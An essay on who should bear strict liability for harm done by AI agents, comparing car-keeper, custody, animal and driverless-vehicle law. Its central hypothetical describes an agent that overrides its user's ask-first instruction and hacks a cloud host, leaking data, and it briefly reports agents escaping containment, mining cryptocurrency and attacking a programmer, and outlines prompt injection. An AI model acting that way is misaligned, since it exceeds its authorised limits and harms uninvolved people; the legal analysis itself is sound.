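# Who Is the Operator of an AI Agent? Strict Liability When Developer, Platform, Deployer and User All Have a Hand in It

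## The firms and people behind an AI agent, and why a strict liability rule must name one

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal someone gives it. It can send a payment or change a database record itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. When an agent harms somebody, the victim needs a person or company to claim against, because software owns nothing and cannot be sued.

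Several parties are usually involved in the same AI agent. One firm trained the model, another turned it into a product, a third may have used that product in its own business, and an individual typed the request. Most compensation law assigns liability to whoever was careless. Strict liability requires compensation for harm without proof that the defendant was careless, so legislators who impose it must specify who pays. In laws on cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and polluted sites, they have called this person the "keeper" or the "operator", and they have defined the term differently each time.

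The definition of "operator" is still unsettled for AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) found, as of October, no legal regime that divides responsibility among the parties behind an agent, and no court ruling on an agent's act as such. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on 2 December, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

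### What each layer can change

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) is a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator. It was written by a working group of more than twenty people from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The paper makes no policy recommendations, but its detailed annex lists what each party behind an AI agent does and does not control.

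The model developer trains the AI model that the agent runs on. It chooses the training data, tests the model for unsafe behaviour and builds in guardrails, so it has more influence than anyone else over whether the agent follows instructions and refuses illegal acts. But it knows little about the jobs the agent will do. Other people write the prompts, and other firms may fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it can cut off a customer, but one that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back.

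Tooling providers supply the tools a model uses to act, such as a browser or a connection to a payment service. They decide how a tool works and who may use it, but not when or why an agent uses it. Platform providers let others build or run agents on their systems. They set the terms of use, choose which models and applications to host and keep the platform secure, while the customer designs the finished agent.

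The system provider combines a model and tools into an agent and offers it to customers. This firm writes the agent's standing instructions, picks its tools, sets the order of its steps and decides where the agent must wait for human approval. It cannot control the quality of the data its customers supply or how far they rely on the results.

A deployer is an organisation that uses an agent for its own purposes. It sets the agent's permissions (which files it may read, change or delete) and organises human supervision. How much more it can do depends on whether it ordered a custom system or bought one off the shelf, but either way it cannot repair a flaw in a model it did not train. The last party is the end user, the individual who gives the agent its task. End users can word the goal carefully, add limits, watch the agent work and reject actions that need their approval.

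Those further along the chain therefore have less influence over the agent's basic behaviour but know more about its actual use. Members of IMDA's group disagreed about what this means for developers' duties. Some thought model developers should deal only with general risks, such as invented facts or data leaks, because nobody can anticipate every use of a general model. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model and should have the heavier duty.

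In practice one firm often fills several of these roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents thirty widely used agents and finds that control over them is fragmented in different ways. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, and can see the setting in which the agent works. HubSpot, which sells business software, offers an agent builder called Breeze that runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot's customers design their own agents by filling in templates, and once an automatic trigger is in place, those agents can act without anyone approving each step. Neither HubSpot nor its customer fully controls, or can fully see, what the other contributed. Almost all thirty agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so model development is concentrated in three companies even where the other roles are spread across many firms.

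Some harm is not caused by any single developer, platform, deployer or user. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) points to long sequences of actions, stored memory and third-party add-ons that no one party designed or controlled from end to end.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* separates the question of who is responsible from that of which standard of liability applies to them. The three standards that matter most here differ in how much they help identify the responsible person.

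In negligence, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. Singapore's courts find a duty where harm was reasonably foreseeable and the parties had a sufficiently close relationship in law, unless policy reasons weigh against it. No statute has to name the defendant, because anyone who owed a duty and carelessly caused the loss can be liable. Where several people were careless, the court divides liability between them.

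Product liability makes those who made or sold a defective product pay for the harm it causes. Lawyers usually class it as a kind of strict liability because the victim need not prove carelessness but must still prove a defect, which is traced back to the maker. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that makers are generally not liable for misuse they could not reasonably foresee or for changes made after the sale, a limit that matters for software its users keep reconfiguring. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks the existing categories can be extended, and proposes that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Singapore's product rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI, whereas the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will cover defective AI systems that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026.

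Strict liability in the narrower sense, as in laws on aircraft or nuclear plants, requires neither carelessness nor a defect. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine. Under its rule, a person who brings onto land something likely to do damage if it escapes must pay for that damage, however careful they were. Some of IMDA's members saw a useful analogy between such an escape and an agent's unexpected behaviour, but others were wary of calling an agent a dangerous thing.

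Only this narrower kind depends on the definition of the operator, the person a strict liability rule requires to pay. With no carelessness or defect to trace, the court has only a harm, the thing that caused it, and everyone who had something to do with that thing. Even *Rylands* involved more than one such person. The defendant's building contractors had been careless, but the judges held the defendant himself liable because he had brought the water there. An AI agent has half a dozen people in a similar position, and a statute that made "the operator" liable without defining the word would leave the victim arguing over which of them to sue, roughly as under negligence.

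### Alice, company Y and cloud host Z

IMDA's group tested negligence and strict liability on a hypothetical case. Company Y offers a personal assistant that operates a computer for its customers. Y's terms of use allow everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal ones. Y also warns in the terms that the agent may sometimes do unexpected things, and states that users remain responsible for whatever it does.

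Alice is one of those customers. She gives the agent a secure link to a document with her name, telephone number and credit card details, including a payment limit. A cloud provider, Z, hosts the document. As a precaution, she also tells the agent with every new task to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, such as making purchases or accessing sensitive data that she has not authorised.

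One day she tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. At that hour Z's service is down for maintenance, as its service agreement permits, so the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get it, despite Z's industry-standard security measures. The intrusion prolongs the outage, costs Z money and makes other customers' documents public. Some of the people whose details leak become victims of identity theft. The reasoning text the model generated beforehand describes the break-in as a high-impact action that required Alice's consent, but gives two reasons to go ahead without it: Alice was asleep, and the class might soon be full.

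When the group met, this was a thought experiment. Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that by August, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of containment and hacked other companies.

It is hard to find anyone in the story who was careless. The model developer may have trained the model to follow instructions, fitted it with guardrails against illegal acts and warned its customers about the remaining weaknesses. The group thought these measures reasonable, but a developer could take all of them and still see this happen, because guardrails on general-purpose agents (agents not built for one task or sector, so that the user decides what they are for) have known limits. The browser tool worked properly, carrying out the clicks the model chose. It would be easier to fault its supplier if the break-in had run through a website already known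 to be harmful, which a blocklist could have stopped. Y may have tested the agent and built in a way for users to approve actions, and its terms disclosed the remaining risk in general words.

Alice did more than most people would. The group suggested measuring her against a "reasonable non-technical user". She could in theory have stayed up to watch the screen, but an assistant that needs constant watching doesn't save any work. Members also wondered whether companies whose systems agents visit, such as Z, should now defend against agents specifically, for example with CAPTCHAs. That may become a fair expectation, but it was not obviously one when Z followed industry practice.

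Even if somebody was careless, the victims would have to show that this defendant owed them a duty, and a duty from Y to every stranger whose data sits on some server comes close to a duty to the whole world. They would also have to prove what caused the break-in. The main evidence would be the model's own reasoning text, and researchers disagree about how faithfully such text reflects what happens inside a model. A court might also find the harm too remote, on the ground that a break-in at a cloud host was not a foreseeable result of a class booking. Some members replied that only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not the manner in which it came about. A firm that releases a trading agent can foresee financial loss, even if it never imagined that the agent would cause it by stealing from other accounts. On this view, the unpredictability of agents is itself foreseeable, and whoever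 releases or uses one accepts it.

Commentators disagree about how much of this is peculiar to AI. Most of IMDA's group thought that contract and negligence could handle many cases, though with serious problems of proof. Herbosch goes further and argues that courts already face such difficulties in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure whether better treatment would have saved the patient. That argument is persuasive on causation but helps less with Alice's case, where the problem may be that nobody did anything wrong.

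Contracts will not fill the gap either. They generally bind only the people who made them, and the strangers whose identities were stolen had no contract with Y, Alice or the model developer. Y's disclaimer might weaken Alice's own claim against Y, but the strangers never agreed to it, and courts may give such warnings little weight anyway. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users know to check them. That case concerned published words rather than a break-in, so it is only weak evidence of how a court would treat Y's disclaimer.

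This leaves the strangers to bear their own loss unless a rule makes someone pay regardless of fault. IMDA's group considered letting victims claim against any of several firms, or making one firm pay first and recover from the rest. It concluded that choosing those firms would be complex.

### Other meanings of "operator"

The AI industry already uses "operator" in a different sense. In Anthropic's documents, an operator is a business that builds on the company's Claude models. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, from a site that tracks companies' policies, gives the example of a firm that runs a Claude-powered medical or legal app and must tell its users that AI does not replace professional advice. According to ConductAtlas' *Operator and User Softcoded Permission Hierarchy*, Anthropic sets the outer limits on the model's behaviour, operators adjust the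 defaults within those limits, and users adjust what the operators leave open. This hierarchy determines who may configure a model, but not who must compensate a third party for harm.

The word "operator" has other meanings too. OpenAI gave the name to its first agent, released in January 2025 (Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2025). Staufer and colleagues' index uses an academic scale of autonomy on which an operator is a user who directs the system closely. IMDA's annex describes an "orchestration layer operator", a service that configures and runs multi-step agents for its clients. The EU's AI Act gives the word its widest meaning, covering the provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that one collective word lets legislators write common provisions for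 everyone and then give each role its own duties. The Act's definition would be nearly useless for strict liability because it includes almost every firm in the chain. It would also leave out Alice, since the Act does not count people who use AI for private purposes as deployers.

Below, "operator" means whoever a strict liability rule names as the one who must pay, and this definition replaces the senses above.

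### Three deployments

Three deployments will serve as test cases for each definition. Deployment A is Alice's assistant, a general-purpose agent that Y runs on its own servers using another firm's model. ChatGPT Agent is a real-world variant in which one company is both the system provider and the model developer.

In deployment B, a company puts an agent on its website to answer customers and carry out requests such as changing an order or paying a refund. A software firm built the agent and sells it as a service, and a third firm supplies the model. Control is split much as it is with HubSpot's Breeze, except that this agent deals with the public.

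In Deployment C, no company stands between the developers and the user. Someone downloads an open-weight model, connects it to freely available agent software and runs both on a computer at home. IMDA describes OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, as having broad access to and control over its user's device by default. A self-hosted agent (one that runs on its user's own machine) can have the same access and control with no firm monitoring it.

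| | A: Alice's hosted assistant | B: a company's customer-facing agent | C: a self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A separate firm that sells Y access | A separate firm that sells the software firm access | A firm that published the weights |
| System provider | Y | The software firm | In effect the user, who assembles the parts |
| Deployer | None | The company | None |
| End user | Alice | The company's customer | The person who runs it |
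| Who can switch it off | Alice, Y, the model developer | The company, the software firm, the model developer | Only the user |

### Four questions for any definition

One way to choose the liable party is to ask who controls the risk, because liability changes behaviour only if it falls on someone who can do something about the danger. IMDA's group would generally allocate responsibility by control, access to information and closeness to the end user. In deployment A, these factors point to different parties. The model developer shaped the agent's tendencies months earlier, Y chose its tools and approval points, and Alice set the task. Some members objected that strict liability treats firms that test thoroughly no differently from firms that do not, but this seems overstated, because a firm that tests well should have fewer accidents to pay for. The same members' worry about users is harder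 to dismiss, because if Alice never pays, she has less reason to be careful about what she asks for.

The second question is who benefits. It rests on an old intuition about fairness, that whoever profits from something risky should also bear the losses. IMDA lists the distribution of benefits among the factors that may matter when nobody could foresee what an agent did. In deployment B, the company saves on staff and the software firm earns its fee, so at least two parties benefit. In C, the user gets nearly all of the direct benefit, though the developer of the free model may gain in reputation. Herbosch warns, drawing on economics, that heavy liability can discourage uses society would want when much of the benefit goes to people other than those who would have to pay.

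A definition is also of little use if a stranger cannot tell whom it describes. Z's logs would show an intruder, and perhaps an internet address, but they might not show that the intruder was an agent, or whose it was. Of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only seven published stable identifiers and address ranges by which a website could recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where they came from. Such a signature identifies OpenAI but not the customer who gave the instruction, which makes a firm in Y's position much easier to find than Alice. Registers that tie each agent to a verified person could solve this problem, though with drawbacks for privacy. *Accountable yet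 Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes such a scheme for China, stresses that individuals and small businesses have good reason not to show their legal identity to every platform their agents visit. The operator is hardest to identify in Deployment C, because the user may be the only person who knows that the agent exists.

The last question is who can pay or insure. In 1944 Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued in *Escola* that a manufacturer can insure against the risk of injury and spread the cost over the public as part of doing business. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) accepts that reasoning for most companies that train or deploy AI. It fits the software firm in B, and Y if Y is large enough. IMDA's members doubted whether it covers every harm an agent might do, since the damage can spread widely and unpredictably and firms may refuse an unlimited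 risk, so they discussed capping the amount. In C the argument applies only if the law also holds the model developer liable, because a private person with a downloaded model has no customers over whom to spread the cost, and the damage from a leak like the one at Z could exceed everything that person owns.

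## The keeper of a car

A car can involve almost as many parties as an AI agent. One company builds it, a leasing firm may own it, an employer may pay for it, and someone else may be driving when it hits a pedestrian. German law has imposed strict liability for road accidents since 1909, and it places that liability on one of these parties, the keeper (*Halter*), even if the keeper was not in the car.

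### The German rule

Under section 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act* (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, or StVG), the keeper ("vehicle holder" in the official English translation) owes compensation if the operation of a motor vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property. The driver is also liable unless they show that the accident was not their fault. In an ordinary accident, the Act caps the keeper's liability without fault at five million euros for deaths and injuries and one million for property damage. Victims who want more must rely on other rules, such as negligence.

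The courts interpret "operation" according to the rule's purpose. Krizic, a law student at Bonn who has summarised the case law, quotes the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, describing strict liability as something imposed in return for permission to create a source of danger by using a vehicle. The harm must therefore come from the dangers of the car as a means of transport. In 2015 the court applied section 7 to a tanker whose leaking hose had sprayed heating oil over a house and the street, because the tanker was unloading on a public road. In 2023 it refused to apply the section to a harvesting machine that had leaked diesel over a grape crop, because the machine was driving through the vineyard only to harvest. A statute on AI agents would need a similar boundary, but it would be harder to draw because a general-purpose agent has no single function like transport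 and may book a class one minute and edit a database the next.

The main excuse is force majeure, which the courts define narrowly. The event must come from outside the vehicle's operation, through natural forces or the act of a third person. It must be something that nobody could have foreseen or could have prevented at bearable cost, even with the utmost care, and it must not be so frequent that keepers have to accept it. A brake failure does not qualify, because it comes from the car itself.

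### Leased, rented and shared cars

Section 7 does not define the keeper, so the courts have. Verkehrsrecht aktuell's *Durchsuchung im Bußgeldverfahren* (2014) gives the full test as an appeal court in North Rhine-Westphalia applied it. The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle on their own account, drawing the benefit and bearing the costs, and who has the power of disposal that such use requires. Power of disposal means being able to decide why, where and when the vehicle is driven. The courts look at the economic reality, above all at how closely a person is actually connected to the running of the car, so legal title does not settle who the keeper is.

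In that case the authorities had ordered a leasing company to keep a logbook of who drove one of its cars, a duty that also falls on the keeper. The court held that this was the wrong party, because under a normal long-term lease the customer is the keeper, although the leasing company still owns the car. Krizic explains that the Federal Court had reached the same view in 1983 because a customer who can use the car whenever and wherever they like is in fact responsible for the danger it creates on the road, and also pays the running costs.

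When someone rents a car for a day, the rental firm remains the keeper, even though the renter decides where to go. According to Krizic, the firm is still using the car on its own account, because hiring something out for money is a way of using it. Austria has a separate statute with the same test. In rulings summarised by JUSLINE, an Austrian legal database, the Supreme Court reasoned that someone who has a car for a few hours or days has no effective means of averting the danger. JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1978/6/8 2Ob78/78* (1978) adds that the legislature did not want the keeper to change with every handover.

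Benefit and power can therefore belong to different people, and the Austrian court then weighs which features matter more in each case. It can also find that a car has several keepers. JUSLINE gives the example of spouses or partners who share the decisions about a car, and in one case the co-keepers were a municipality and a province. Co-keepers are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them.

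The same test applies to cars used in business. An employee who drives the firm's van on the firm's errands does not become its keeper, because the firm pays for the van and decides where it goes. According to JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1962/4/16 IIZR121/60* (1962), a silent partner, who invests in a business without running it, is usually a keeper of the firm's car if they make substantial use of it at their own discretion and share its costs. In JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1981/9/10 8Ob179/81* (1981), several companies formed a consortium and registered a car in its name, but gave it to one member for long-term use at that member's expense. Only that member was the keeper, despite the registration.

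Nobody can opt out by declaring that they are not the keeper, because the test is objective. According to JUSLINE, it makes no difference whether the person sees themselves as one. Company Y runs Alice's assistant, and its terms declare that users remain responsible for whatever the agent does. Under a keeper rule, that clause might decide whether Y or Alice finally bears the loss, but it would not decide whom the strangers in the data leak could sue.

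### Use without the keeper's consent

Under section 7(3), anyone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and permission, such as a thief, is liable instead of the keeper. The keeper remains liable alongside that person if the keeper's own fault made the use possible. Ordinary carelessness, such as leaving the car unlocked, is enough. German traffic rules require drivers to secure their vehicles against unauthorised use.

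The keeper remains liable if the user was employed to operate the vehicle or if the keeper handed it over, even when the user goes beyond the permission given. This covers an employee who takes the delivery van on a private trip, or a friend who borrows a car for the shops and drives it to the coast. The keeper is liable because the keeper chose to put the car in that person's hands, and the victim had no say in the choice.

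### Custody in French law

French law starts from a broader rule. Since a ruling of 1930, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, has held that whoever has custody (*garde*) of a thing, whether a car or a stick, is liable without fault for the harm it does. The court defined custody in the *Franck* case of 1941. Dr Franck had lent his car to his son, and on the night of 24 December 1929 a thief stole it in Nancy, then ran over and killed a postman called Connot. The thief was never identified. The court held that Franck was not liable because he no longer had the use, direction and control of the car, and so no longer had custody of it.

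The French test focuses more on the moment of the accident than the German one does. French judges presume that the owner has custody, but the owner can show that someone else had acquired use, direction and control by then, as a borrower or renter often has. Custody can therefore move with every handover, which the Austrian court wanted to avoid. A custodian also need not understand the thing. In 1984 the Cour de cassation held that a three-year-old who fell from a makeshift swing and injured a playmate's eye with a stick had custody of the stick. When an employee acts on an employer's orders, custody normally stays with the employer, who still directs the use.

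For road accidents, the Badinter law of 5 July 1985 replaced the general rule with a stricter one. It makes the driver or the custodian liable whenever a motor vehicle is "involved" in a traffic accident. Neither can plead force majeure or the act of a third person against the victim. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers recover for their injuries even if they were careless, unless their own conduct was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. The law does not define custody, so the courts still use the formula from *Franck*. But a family like Connot's would now be compensated, because the thief is liable as the driver and French insurance law requires the car's policy to cover even unauthorised drivers.

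### Structure and behaviour

The *Franck* formula works well when the danger depends on how somebody handles the thing, but badly when the danger lies inside the thing itself. In a case the Cour de cassation decided in January 1956, a cylinder of compressed oxygen exploded during delivery. L'Oxygène liquide, the company that had filled and dispatched the cylinder, no longer had possession of it. But whoever carried or received it could only handle it gently and store it properly, and could not know the condition of the metal or the gas. The court ruled that an owner who entrusts a thing to someone else remains liable unless that person also received every means of preventing the harm.

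Legal writers describe the result as a division of custody, an idea Berthold Goldman developed in his 1946 thesis. The holder of a thing has custody of its *behaviour*, meaning how they move, store and use it. The maker keeps custody of its *structure*, meaning what is inside it. The carrier is therefore liable when a cylinder falls off a badly loaded lorry, and the maker is liable when it bursts by itself.

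AI agents seem to fit this division well. The model developer would have custody of the structure, meaning the trained weights and the tendencies that training produced. The user would have custody of the behaviour, through the task, the permissions and the decision to leave the agent running unattended. The system provider would be harder to place, since it writes standing instructions that work partly like construction and partly like use. The division also matches what people can do. Alice could not inspect the weights of her assistant's model, just as a delivery driver could not look inside a steel cylinder.

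It fails, however, on the facts of Alice's case. The people whose data leaked would argue that the break-in came from the model's trained readiness to get round obstacles, and so from its structure. The developer would answer that the model broke in only because Y had given it a browser and Alice had given it a midnight deadline with the card details out of reach. Both could be right, and the same model might never have harmed anyone in a product without those tools. To decide which custodian must pay, a court would have to find out why the agent acted as it did. Victims face the same problem of proof in negligence, and strict liability was supposed to remove it.

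French courts had the same difficulty with much simpler objects. After a bottle or a television set explodes, little evidence may remain to show whether the glass was faulty or somebody had knocked or overheated it. A victim could lose by suing the holder when the cause was structural, or the maker when it was not. It was also unclear how long a maker kept custody of something that had passed through several owners and repairers. The courts largely confined the division of custody between maker and holder to things with an internal force, and in 2003 the Cour de cassation declined to apply it to cigarettes. By then the division had also lost much of its purpose, because a French statute of 1998 gave victims a direct claim against the makers of defective products.

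An agent has an internal force, so it would pass that test. A legislator who wanted to keep the division could let victims claim the full sum from either custodian, and leave the developer and user to argue about structure and behaviour afterwards in a recourse action. They at least have contracts, logs and technical staff. But Alice would then be liable to the strangers for the whole loss, however small her part in it.

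### The keeper of an animal

An animal acts on its own, whereas a car needs a driver, so an animal is the more obvious comparison for an AI agent. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers how English law should respond to agents that commit crimes. One option Krook proposes is to adapt the Animals Act 1971, which governs liability for animals in England and Wales, and treat the user as the agent's keeper. An agent could count as a "dangerous species" if it had known criminal tendencies, lacked safeguards, or was built on an open model that nobody had tested for dangerous behaviour. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be responsible for what followed.

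Krook also raises the main objection. If an agent misbehaves only sporadically, it may never have shown dangerous behaviour before, so its user cannot know that this particular agent is dangerous. The user would then escape liability, and the rule would depend on foreseeability after all.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because knowledge matters under only one of the Act's two rules. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable whatever they knew about that animal. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. For other species, such as dogs and horses, the keeper is liable only if they knew the animal had a characteristic that made the harm likely or likely to be severe. Whether a user's knowledge matters therefore depends on how a legislator classifies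 agents. If agents with access to payments and other people's servers were classified as dangerous, Alice's liability would not depend on what she knew about hers.

Even the rule for ordinary animals reaches further than Krook's objection allows. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), several badly frightened horses broke out of their field at night, and one collided with a car. The House of Lords held the owners liable by three votes to two, although they had fenced the field adequately, because horses are known to bolt in such circumstances even though they normally do not. A court could reason the same way about an agent. Developers and users increasingly know that agents sometimes get around an obstacle when they cannot complete a task in the permitted way, although no particular user can predict when. Krook cites an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training although the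 task did not call for it, and another agent that published a hostile article about a programmer who had rejected its code. Users will find it harder to plead ignorance as more such incidents are reported.

The more serious weakness is whom the comparison makes liable. The Act defines the keeper as whoever owns the animal or has it in their possession, so a breeder who has sold a dog is no longer its keeper. That seems fair, because breeders have only a rough influence on temperament, while the owner trains and handles the dog for years. A model developer, however, largely determines how an agent behaves and can change that behaviour overnight with an update the user never notices. Krook also proposes strict liability offences for developers whose agents cause systemic risks, meaning harm to whole societies or infrastructures, but the animal comparison alone gives no reason to include developers.

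It would be useful to borrow the Act's rule that if the owner of an animal is under sixteen, the head of the household is also its keeper. Many teenagers have access to agents, and German law has no equally simple rule for minors. Krizic notes that keeping a car is a matter of fact, so a minor could in principle be its keeper, and prefers to protect minors by requiring their parents' involvement, as when a minor makes a contract.

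### Who keeps the three agents

The German test is clearest for deployment B, the agent on a company's website. The company pays for the agent and saves on staff, so it uses the agent on its own account. It also decides where the agent works and for what purpose, over months or years. The software firm that supplies the agent resembles the leasing company, and the customers resemble passengers. A stranger whose money went to the wrong account would sue the company that owns the website, which is also the party they could most easily find.

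The comparison with leasing is imperfect because the company in B shares control of the agent with the software firm, whereas the Federal Court stressed that the lessee had unrestricted power over the car. The company can change the agent's tasks and permissions, but the firm can alter the agent remotely and decides which model it runs on. If the firm decides enough about daily operation, a court could treat it as a second keeper. The Austrian rule on co-keepers would then let the victim claim full compensation from either keeper.

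The user is just as clearly the keeper in Deployment C, where someone runs an agent at home on a downloaded model, but the result is less satisfactory. The user supplies the computer and electricity, takes the benefit, chooses the tasks and has the only off switch. The developer who published the weights is like someone who has given away a car. French law would also give the user custody of the agent's behaviour, but might leave the developer with custody of its structure. Holding a private person liable works for cars because a number plate leads the victim to the keeper and compulsory insurance pays when the keeper cannot, but the user in C has neither.

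Alice's case, deployment A, is harder. A literal reading of the test points to her, because she chose the occasion, the destination and the time (a popular class, bookable at midnight) and stood to gain the place. Yet a taxi passenger also chooses the occasion, destination and time, and nobody regards the passenger as the taxi's keeper. The taxi firm earns the fare, pays for fuel and repairs, and decides which trips it accepts. Y does the equivalent of all this. It pays for the computing, chooses the tools, forbids some uses in its terms and can shut the agent down.

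A long car lease makes the customer a keeper because long possession brings control over how the car is used and paid for. Alice may subscribe for years, but she remains more like a passenger because her control does not grow with time. After three years she can still only word her requests and approve or refuse the actions the agent shows her, so the Austrian court's remark that short-term renters cannot effectively avert the danger still fits her. Y is therefore the better candidate, possibly with Alice as a co-keeper if her plan charged her for each task and let her set the agent's permissions in detail.

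The model developer in A is not a keeper under any of these readings, because it decides nothing about individual tasks. (In the ChatGPT Agent variant it is, since OpenAI fills both roles.) This is the main limit of the keeper test. Focusing on the person who controls the use of an ordinary car makes sense because the danger depends largely on how often, where and when the car is on the road. If the maker contributes a defect, product liability covers it. An agent, however, can cause serious harm during a harmless task, through a choice that its training made more or less likely. The test places liability on somebody close to the harm who is usually easy to identify in business settings, but the firm that could do most to prevent the next break-in pays only if a contract or another rule passes the cost on to it. Lawmakers have already had to consider the same problem with driverless cars.

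### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Section 7(3) relieves the keeper of a car used without the keeper's knowledge and permission only by putting another person in the keeper's place. Franck escaped liability in the same way, because the thief had taken over the use, direction and control that he had lost. Alice's agent went ahead without asking, although she had told it to ask before doing anything sensitive. She or Y might compare this to the use of a stolen car, but the argument fails because nobody takes over an agent when it goes beyond its instructions. Accepting it would leave the victims with one fewer defendant and no replacement.

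A closer parallel in the same subsection is the employee who takes the van further than the boss allowed. The keeper remains liable when the employee exceeds the permission, because the keeper chose to hand over the task and the means of carrying it out. The result is the same for escaped animals. Under the Animals Act, someone who loses possession of an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one, and the French civil code holds the owner or user of an animal liable whether it was in their custody or had strayed or escaped. Force majeure would not be a defence either, since an agent's own decision, like a brake failure, comes from inside its operation.

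Theft is a better comparison when an outsider hijacks the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker thereby uses the agent for their own ends. By analogy with section 7(3), the attacker would be liable instead of the keeper, and the keeper would also be liable if careless, for example after giving an agent that reads strangers' emails unrestricted access to a bank account. A court might doubt, however, that such an attack relieves even a careful keeper, because the attacker never takes the agent away and may divert it for only a few seconds while it goes on working for its keeper. Prompt injection is also common enough that a court could expect keepers to reckon with it, which would rule out force majeure.

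Victims would gain little from a claim against an attacker nobody can identify, as Connot's family found in 1941. French law solved this by making the stolen car's insurer pay. Doing the same for agents would require insurance that covers the agent no matter who is directing it, including someone who has broken in.

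## The operator of a car that drives itself

Legislators who dealt with driverless cars had to decide who the operator is when software does the steering. The keeper rule applies without a driver, but much of the rest of road law requires one, so several legislatures have written new definitions since 2012. Some of these definitions determine who is responsible for a traffic offence, such as running a red light, while others determine who compensates the person the car hit. Most of the American definitions concern fines, though they are easily mistaken for rules about compensation.

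### Engaging it or owning it: California and Texas

*Section 38750* of the California Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The definition is part of the rules on permits for testing and selling such cars, and it gives nobody a claim for damages. An injured pedestrian still has to prove negligence or a defect. The section helps victims more by separately requiring the manufacturer to show that it could pay judgments of up to five million dollars.

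The definition did not settle who gets a traffic ticket, because police who stopped an empty car had nobody to give one to. The California Legislature's *CA AB1777*, a bill that became law in 2024, lets police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance starting in July 2026, but it keeps the same definition of the operator.

It can be unclear who "engages" a robotaxi, because the passenger orders the car and tells it where to go. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a draft of its testing rules, defines passengers as people who may summon a car or enter a destination but do not engage the technology. That leaves the company that runs the fleet as the one that engages it.

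In 2017 the Texas Legislature made the owner of the automated driving system the operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and vehicle laws, in section 545.453 of the Transportation Code. The Legislature replaced that rule in 2025 with *S.B. No. 2807*, and section 545.453 now only grants a power to make regulations. Under section 545.454, the driving system itself is now the operator whenever it is driving. Tickets go to the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle runs under a state authorisation, to the authorisation's holder. Companies need an authorisation to carry passengers or goods without a human driver. To get one, they must identify themselves and their vehicles to the state, and they or the manufacturer must confirm that each vehicle can obey traffic law, records its journeys and can bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails.

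The 2025 act also replaced the word "solely" with "including". A lawyer could now argue that the system is the operator in a claim for damages too, but that would do little for the victim. Another Texas bill, *Texas House Bill HB5117* (2025), would have made the system's manufacturer the operator for the sole purpose of deciding liability after a collision. The act that passed has no such provision, but it does require liability insurance or self-insurance for every driverless vehicle. For rides ordered through an app, it counts the car as a ride-hailing driver, so the insurance minimums for those drivers apply.

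### Declaring oneself the operator

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the American states, drafts model statutes for the states to adopt. Its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019) lets a company volunteer to be the operator of a self-driving car.

The company declares to the state's vehicle agency that it is an "automated-driving provider". It can do so only if it has played a substantial part in developing a driving system, has filed a safety assessment with the federal road safety regulator, or is on that regulator's register of manufacturers. It swears that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities and that sufficient evidence shows its cars can obey the rules of the road. It then designates particular cars and becomes their "exclusive operator" whenever they drive themselves, whoever owns them. The commission gives the example of a carmaker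 that sells automated cars to private buyers and remains the provider for all of them.

Becoming a provider is voluntary. Companies have a reason to volunteer because an owner cannot register an automated car unless a provider has designated it, and people are unlikely to buy a car they can't legally use on the road. The commission deliberately left open what kind of company a provider would be. Its comments mention software developers, carmakers, component suppliers, data providers, fleet companies and even insurers.

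This rule also concerns traffic offences. The provider gets the speeding ticket, and the act leaves claims for damages to other law. Each provider must, however, permanently appoint the state agency to receive court papers in any action over a car's automated driving, so a victim always has an address at which to serve a claim.

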